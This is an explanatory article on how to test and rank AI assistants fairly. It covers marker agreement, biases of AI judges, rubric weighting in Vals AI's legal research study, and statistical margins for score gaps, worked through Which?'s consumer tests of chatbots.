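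But each marker passed 80 answers, and two people who handed out 80 passes at random would also agree often. Both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Cohen's kappa removes this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low figure here reflects a real problem, because a reliability ranking depends on the failures, and the markers agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them failed.

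Kappa also changes with the mix of answers. If both markers had passed 45 answers and failed 35, and each had again passed 10 that the other failed, raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be about 0.60, so it is best to publish the counts as well.

It also matters whether one marker is consistently stricter. If the same marker were stricter on all 20 disputed answers, that marker would pass 70 answers and the other would pass 90. Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.41, but a ranking could be more misleading. If the lenient marker graded one assistant and the strict marker another, two equally good assistants could finish 20 points apart. A marker who grades one assistant's answer to a question should therefore grade every assistant's answer to it.

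If kappa is low, the markers should discuss the disputed answers to find out which rules they read differently. They can then clarify the rubric and mark a new sample, because agreement on answers they have just discussed would prove little.

### Marking by AI

Five assistants answering 200 questions produce 1,000 answers. If two people each mark every answer, at four minutes per answer, they need about 133 hours in total. An AI judge, a model that grades other models' answers, is far cheaper. If it processes 2,000 tokens per answer at $5 per million tokens, marking all 1,000 costs $10.

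*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper takes this as support for using AI judges for screening in some settings, but not as proof that they are reliable in every field. That caution seems right, since 80% agreement can be little better than chance when most answers pass.

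#### Order and length

AI judges tend to favour the first answer they see. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with human ones in several languages. When the judges decided which of two answers was more truthful and then saw the pair in reverse order, they gave the same verdict only 62% of the time. In 13% of the comparisons they chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 2% whichever came second.

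*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair of answers in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie. A tester can also avoid effects of answer order by having the judge mark each answer separately against a reference answer, as right-or-wrong tests normally do.

That doesn't remove the preference for long answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a tie and the AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o mini favoured long answers considerably more than people did, but Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. People also prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of voice models, the measured preference was 17.3% among AI judges and 12.9% among humans.

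*Judging the Judges* (2026) measures such biases with pairs of answers that ought to tie. To test for order bias, the researchers show the judge two identical answers. The bias is the share of pairs in which it prefers the first minus the share in which it prefers the second. If those shares were 30% and 10%, with ties for the rest, the bias would be +0.2. The same method works for length if one answer is a wordier version of the other.

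#### The judge's own family

A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts this effect at 10% to 25%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that the effect is hard to measure, because a model from the judge's family may have written the better answer.

Human marks can separate the two explanations. Suppose people pass 84 out of 100 answers from each of two assistants. If the judge passes 90 from the assistant in its own family and 84 from the other, quality can't explain the extra six. A tester can reduce the risk by using judges from several companies, or from one with no product in the ranking. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's bias can also extend to particular model families. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM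 Judges* (2026) reports that labels saying who wrote an answer sway AI judges too, so testers should hide names from them as well as from people.

#### Checking the judge against people

The most worrying bias in a reliability ranking is probably towards a confident tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that AI judges reward this tone even when the content is wrong. Suppose assistant A gets 20% of questions wrong and assistant B gets 10% wrong. The judge marks 5% of each assistant's correct answers as wrong. It catches 80% of B's errors but only 40% of A's, because A sounds more confident. A then scores 88% and B scores 87.5%, so the less reliable assistant ranks higher.

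A's measured error rate = 0.4 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 12%

B's measured error rate = 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

Assistant A finishes ahead despite making twice as many mistakes, so a single agreement figure for the whole test isn't enough. The tester has to check the judge separately for each assistant.

People can check the judge's marking efficiently by re-marking every answer it failed and a random sample of those it passed. Suppose the judge fails 30 of an assistant's 200 answers, and people confirm 24 of those failures. They also check 40 of the 170 passes and find two that should have failed, or 5%, which suggests about 8.5 errors among all the passes. The corrected error rate is (24 + 8.5) ÷ 200, or about 16%. The 8.5 is a rough estimate based on only two answers, so a close ranking would need a larger sample of passes. Checking only the failures, as the EBU apparently did for the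 most part, would give 12%.

### Choosing the weights

If the rubric has several criteria, the tester may want to combine them into one score. *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, does this for legal research. It put 200 questions on American law to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers who weren't allowed to use generative AI. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers.

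| Criterion | What the markers looked for | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct substance, with no serious errors or omissions | 0–3 | 50% |
| Authoritativeness | Citations to relevant law that is still valid | 0–3 | 40% |
| Appropriateness | A clear answer, ready to share with a client | 0–2 | 10% |

The marking followed most of the procedure above. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing where it came from, and anyone who graded one answer to a question graded all the answers to it. Vals AI removed links to private databases that would have identified a product. It averaged the marks and sent every zero to a third marker. Even so, ChatGPT received an average of half a point on a question it hadn't attempted to answer, "for unknown reasons". Vals AI would have known why if it had required markers to write down their reasons.

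Vals AI discloses that at least one of the tested companies is its customer. It also lets companies withdraw before publication, so a company whose product does badly can keep it out of the ranking. Some companies that had signed up for legal research in an earlier study chose not to take part in this one.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The rubric probably explains part of the gap. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which a client might have preferred, but these often left out points that the reference answers included.

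A criterion's influence on the total depends on both its weight and how much the scores differ. All four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, which had a weight of 0.5, so accuracy could separate their totals by at most 1.5 points. ChatGPT's 80% matched the specialist products' average. The specialists led ChatGPT by an average of 6 points on authoritativeness, which had a weight of 0.4, so that lead was worth 2.4 points in the total. Citations, scored under authoritativeness, therefore did more than accuracy to put the specialists ahead, although accuracy had the larger weight.

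#### Trying other weights

Before publishing, a tester should check whether the order depends on the chosen weights. An assistant that is best on every criterion, as Counsel Stack was, will come first whatever the weights are. If no assistant is, the tester can recalculate the ranking with many other reasonable sets of weights.

The EBU's figures make a good example, although the EBU didn't combine its criteria in this way. A weighted average of the problem rates for accuracy, sourcing and context in the earlier table gives each assistant a single score, where lower is better. If each criterion gets at least 10% and the weights move in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 36 possible sets of weights.

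Perplexity comes first in all 36. Gemini comes last in 30 and third in the other six, where sourcing counts for only 10% and context for at least 30%. ChatGPT beats Copilot in 21 sets and loses to it in 15, so a publisher of this ranking shouldn't claim that either is better. (Some of the gaps are also small enough to be chance, which changing the weights can't reveal.)

#### When one error should override the average

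Under Vals AI's rubric, a substantively wrong answer with perfect citations and presentation would score 50%, while a completely right answer with perfect presentation but no citations would score 60%. This weighting may be defensible for lawyers, who can follow the citations and find the mistake, but it would be a bad way to mark answers to a parent's question about a child's medicine.

Averaging scores over many answers can rank the more dangerous assistant first. Suppose assistant A scores 90 on 199 answers and 0 on one that recommends ten times the safe dose, for an average of 89.55. Assistant B scores 89 on all 200 answers and ranks second.

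A rubric for everyday questions should give a wrong answer no credit for style or sources. It should also have a separate box to tick for dangerous errors. An expert should confirm each tick before the tester caps the assistant's overall mark, as Stiftung Warentest caps a product's grade.

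## Working out whether a difference is real

After the marking, the tester has to decide which gaps between the assistants' scores reflect more than luck. Which?'s September 2025 test is a good worked example because it was careful and most of its scores were close.

Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The researchers used a clean browser each time, with a UK internet address, on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they reset to the same state between runs. Experts, including staff from Which?'s money and legal helplines, marked the answers on five criteria, including accuracy and ethical responsibility, such as clearly warning the user to see a doctor. Which? combined the marks into a score out of 100: Perplexity got 71, Google's AI Overviews 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55.

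Laughlin says in *Can you trust AI?*, Which?'s longer article on the test, that each of the four topics also included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. With 40 questions, a single answer can move a tool's score by up to 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between first and third place.

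Which? did a lot well. It recorded every answer in text and on video, printed the companies' replies, and disclosed that one tool had answered fewer questions than the others. But it didn't publish margins of error, or the marks for each question, which readers could have used to calculate them.

### How big a gap has to be

The calculations below therefore use an assumed standard deviation of 20 points for each tool's marks from question to question. The true figure could be higher or lower. In a later test, Which? gave Gemini 90 for its explanation of equity release but an average of 68 overall, which is one hint that marks vary a lot.

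standard error of one score = 20 ÷ √40 ≈ 3.2 points

Testers usually call a gap between two tools real if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, because chance produces a gap that large only 5% of the time when the tools are equally good. If the two tools had answered separate sets of questions, the gap's standard error would be 3.2 × √2, or about 4.5 points, and the gap would have to exceed 8.8 points to count as real.

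But all the tools answered the same questions, so much of the effect of a hard question or a strict marker disappears when the tester subtracts one tool's mark from another's. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic, brought this method, called paired comparison, into a general guide to AI testing in 2024. If r is the correlation between the two tools' marks, then

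standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

If we also assume a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points, and the smallest gap that would count as a real difference falls to 6.2. Which? could calculate the standard error without these assumptions by subtracting one tool's mark from the other's on each question, taking the standard deviation of the 40 differences and dividing it by √40.

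#### Fifteen comparisons at once

Six tools make 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and each pair adds to the chance of a false alarm. If all six tools were equally good, at least one of the 15 gaps would exceed 6.2 points in about 37% of such tests. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by 15, which gives each pair a 0.33% chance of a false alarm and raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.94.

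| How the tester judges a gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| As if the tools had answered different questions | 8.8 points |
| Using the fact that they answered the same ones | 6.2 points |
| The same, allowing for 15 comparisons | 9.3 points |

By the last of these thresholds, Meta AI is clearly worse than Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot, which beat it by 13 to 16 points. It also finished 15 points behind AI Overviews, but that score has a separate problem, described below. No gap among the other five tools meets the threshold. Perplexity's 7-point lead over ChatGPT would count if someone had decided before the test to compare only those two, but not if they picked the pair after seeing the scores.

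It is unclear whether Meta AI's 9-point gap behind ChatGPT is real. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses Holm's correction, a slightly less strict method that tests the clearest gap against the strictest threshold, then relaxes the threshold a little after each gap that passes. For ChatGPT and Meta AI, the threshold is just under 9.0 points, so the gap barely passes. However, the published scores are whole numbers, and the gap before rounding could be anything from 8 to 10 points.

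The scores also differ between reports. In January 2026 the news agency dpa gave the same six tools, in the same order, scores of 72, 70, 68, 67, 65 and 54, according to The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows*. The article doesn't explain the differences. None is larger than one point, but they widen the gap between ChatGPT and Meta AI from 9 points to 11, which is enough to pass every threshold in the table. A conclusion about that gap isn't secure if it depends on which report is used.

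Perplexity's score counts clarity and ethical warnings as well as accuracy, so dpa's description of it as "72% correct answers" is wrong, as is the label "reliability score" in MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025).

#### If the assumption is wrong

The bars are proportional to the assumed standard deviation. If it were 10 points instead of 20, the bar for 15 comparisons would be 4.6, and ChatGPT would be clearly behind Perplexity and Gemini and clearly ahead of Meta AI. If it were 30 points, the bar would be 13.9, and even Copilot's lead over Meta AI would be in doubt.

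The top places are uncertain in all these cases. Perplexity's 3-point lead over Copilot would pass only if the standard deviation were about 6 points, which would mean that nearly every answer got a similar mark.

It is better to calculate a margin for the gap between two scores than to check whether the margins around each score overlap, as readers often do. The overlap rule is too strict. With a margin of 6.2 points on each side, two scores have to be more than 12 points apart before their margins separate, although a single paired comparison needs a gap of only 6.2. If the range around the gap includes zero, the order of the two tools is "unresolved", the term used in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

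### Which?'s money test of 2026

In a later test, Which? asked five tools 15 personal finance questions. Gemini scored 68, Copilot 66, AI Overviews 63, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 60 each. Under the same assumptions, the gap between two tools chosen in advance would have to be about 10 points to count as a real difference, or about 14.5 points if all ten pairs are compared. The largest gap was 8 points, so the test can't show that any of the five is better than any other.

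Perplexity's fall from first place to joint last could be due to chance. It went from 2 points ahead of Gemini to 8 points behind. The standard error of that 10-point swing is about 6 points, so even if neither product had changed, chance would produce a swing at least as large about one time in ten.

The marks for each criterion are more informative than the overall ranking. Each criterion, including accuracy, was worth only 20 of the 100 marks. Perplexity and ChatGPT tied for last on accuracy at 58%, and Perplexity was also well behind all the others on ethical responsibility, at 47%. Someone who never needs reminding to consult an adviser might reasonably ignore the ethical responsibility score.

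In a podcast about the results, Which?'s data journalist called them "just a snapshot". When asked about the companies' objection that they had got different responses, he replied that if Which? could get the bad answers, anybody could, and that even one user in 20 getting them would mean a lot of harm. That is a good reason to warn users, but ranking the tools requires evidence that one gives such answers more often than another.

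### How many questions it would take

A tester can work out the necessary number of questions in advance. For two tools that answer the same questions once each,

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² ÷ (gap to detect)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a gap of the chosen size if it exists. When each tool's marks have a standard deviation of 20 points and the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.5, the differences between them also have a standard deviation of 20 points.

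| True gap | Questions for one planned comparison | Questions when comparing six tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30 | 60 |
| 5 points | 130 | 230 |
| 3 points | 350 | 630 |
| 2 points | 780 | 1,430 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 5,700 |

Telling apart two tools that differ by 2 points, as Perplexity and Gemini did in September 2025, would take about 780 answers from each. At four minutes an answer, marking that many from each of six tools would take more than 300 hours.

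A test with too few questions can also mislead when it does find a difference. With 40 questions and a true lead of 2 points, the better tool would pass the 6.2-point threshold only about 9% of the time. Whenever it did, its measured lead would be at least three times the real one, and headlines would report the exaggerated figure.

Right-or-wrong marks usually vary more than graded ones, so they need more questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through an example with a standard deviation of 33 points for the differences, and finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. (The paper's stated assumptions actually imply a standard deviation of about 29 points and some 730 questions, but the lesson is the same.)

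Official guidance now covers this step. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends balancing statistical power against the budget when choosing how many questions to ask. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. The US standards institute, NIST, issued its own draft guidance in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

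If the budget is fixed, the tester can turn the formula round and ask what gap the test could detect. For 40 questions the answer is about 9 points in a single planned comparison and about 12 when comparing six tools. A tester who learns this beforehand can plan to publish broad groups instead of a strict order. (Repeating the same questions helps much less than adding new ones, for the reasons given earlier.)

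### Questions that belong together

These formulas treat every question as independent evidence, which is wrong if some questions are near copies of one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a maths test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on a multilingual maths test with 2,500 questions.

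Only Galleon's lead is clear, although Dreadnought scored higher on two of the three tests. The programming test is too small to establish a difference. The multilingual test has 250 distinct problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too. The translations therefore add less evidence than new problems would, and the margin of error for Dreadnought's 2.7-point lead runs from 6.1 points ahead to 0.7 behind.

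On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the groups of related questions are of equal size, the tester can average the marks within each group and treat each average as one result.

Which?'s 40 questions were all different, but they covered only four topics, and a tool can be good at one topic and weak at another. Laughlin reports that AI Overviews did better than Gemini on law and health, while Gemini did better on money and on consumer rights and travel. The test is therefore decent evidence about other questions on those four topics, but much weaker evidence about other topics, such as home repairs.

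Neuhof and Benjamini measured how much this matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 prompt wordings. When they counted every answer as separate evidence, each model had its own clear rank. But many ranks became uncertain when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, and any of three models could have been fourth. The choice of subjects mattered more than the choice of wordings. In virology, there was hardly any detectable difference between the models.

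### When one tool doesn't answer everything

Google shows an AI Overview only for some searches. In September 2025 one appeared for 28 of Which?'s 40 questions, so there were 228 answers (5 × 40 + 28) rather than 240. Which? "proportionally adjusted" the AI Overview score and said it remained comparable with the others.

Scaling corrects for the number of missing questions but not for their difficulty. Google's software determined when an overview appeared, and this may well have been when the answer was easier to find. Suppose Gemini averaged 74 on the 28 questions with an overview and about 57 on the other 12, which gives its published score of 69. On the 28 questions that both tools answered, AI Overviews would then be 4 points behind Gemini, not 1 point ahead. If the missing questions were the easier ones, the scaled score would instead make AI Overviews look worse than it was relative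 to Gemini.

Without the marks for each question, the published figures allow AI Overviews a score anywhere from 49, if the 12 missing answers counted as zero, to 79, if they had all been perfect. Perfect marks are unrealistic, and zero is too harsh because a person who gets no overview still has the search results.

A fair table would show AI Overviews' score on the 28 questions it answered, every other tool's score on the same 28, and the number of questions for which no overview appeared. The scores let readers compare the quality of the answers, and the count shows how often a user gets no overview. The tester should also decide before the test how to handle crashes and time-outs, for example by allowing one retry and then recording a failure.

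### Margins for right-or-wrong marks

When every answer is either right or wrong, the usual formula for the margin of error fails in small tests. In NewsGuard's audit of August 2025, Claude gave 3 wrong answers out of 30, an error rate of 10%. The formula gives a 95% range from minus 1% to 21%, but an error rate can't be negative. For an assistant with no wrong answers, it gives a margin of zero, even though 30 questions can't prove that an assistant never makes mistakes.

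*Position* reports simulations of how often such ranges contain the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% range did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. One of the alternatives it recommends is the Wilson interval, from 1927. For a measured rate p, n questions and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

| Wrong answers out of 30 | Measured error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
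|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 3 (Claude) | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 5 (Gemini) | 17% | 7% to 34% |

Even these ranges are too narrow for NewsGuard's audit, because it used three prompts about each claim. If an assistant always did equally well on all three, Claude's result would amount to one failure in ten, with an interval from 2% to 40%.

The Wilson interval describes one assistant. To compare two assistants that answered the same questions, the tester should look at the gap between their scores, which depends only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

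### A result for 40 questions or for all such questions

Perplexity did get the highest marks, and no formula changes that, but the result only covers the 40 questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), separates two measures that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions.

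The margin for benchmark accuracy is smaller because it includes only the variation between runs, not the luck of which questions the tester chose. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the findings, notes that some pairs of models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not on the measure whose margin also includes that luck. The researchers analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks. They also tried a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. It often gave narrower margins but required extra assumptions about the data.

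The calculations above use generalized accuracy because someone choosing an assistant will ask it their own questions. Which? couldn't have given a margin of error for the narrower measure anyway, because it asked each tool each question only once.

### Publishing ranges instead of ranks

Instead of numbering the tools from first to last, a tester can publish the ranks that each could plausibly hold:

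best possible rank = 1 + number of tools that are clearly better

worst possible rank = number of tools − number that are clearly worse

The table applies this to the five tools that answered all of Which?'s questions. Five tools give ten comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 8.9 points. The 9-point gap between ChatGPT and Meta AI is so close to that threshold that the table lists it as unresolved.

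| Tool | Score | 95% range for the score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 65–77 | 1st to 4th |
| Gemini | 69 | 63–75 | 1st to 4th |
| Copilot | 68 | 62–74 | 1st to 4th |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 58–70 | 1st to 5th |
| Meta AI | 55 | 49–61 | 4th or 5th |

Many readers would find groups easier to follow, with Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot at the top and Meta AI at the bottom. ChatGPT is hard to place because the test can separate the top three from Meta AI but can't separate ChatGPT from any of them. The tester can list ChatGPT in both groups or put it between them with a note. Dividing the groups at the largest gap in the scores would give ChatGPT a firmer place than the evidence supports.

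Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can detect gaps too small for anyone to notice. With 10,000 questions and the same assumptions, a gap of 0.4 points would meet the threshold for a single comparison. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin of indifference, such as 2 points, and calling one model better only if the evidence shows it leads by more than that. As with weights, the tester should choose the margin before seeing the scores.

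### Whether readers need a single winner

Most people will use only one assistant, and an editor may want more from weeks of work than a group of four with no clear winner. The scores can still guide a choice, because an unresolved difference doesn't mean the tools are equally reliable. Under the assumptions used here, and with no other information about the five tools in the table, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that Perplexity really was the best of them on questions like these, so someone who had to choose by score alone would be right to choose it.

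But a one-in-three chance of being wrong is high for a headline. Choosing the highest scorer also helps a reader little if the next tool is only a point or two behind, and differences in price, privacy or ease of checking sources could easily matter more. A strict order hurts companies for no good reason, since a product can lose customers by dropping from second place to fourth even when the gap is 2 points.

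An editor can still name the top scorer and the assistant to avoid in one sentence: "Perplexity scored highest, but Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT were too close to separate, and Meta AI did clearly worse than the top three."
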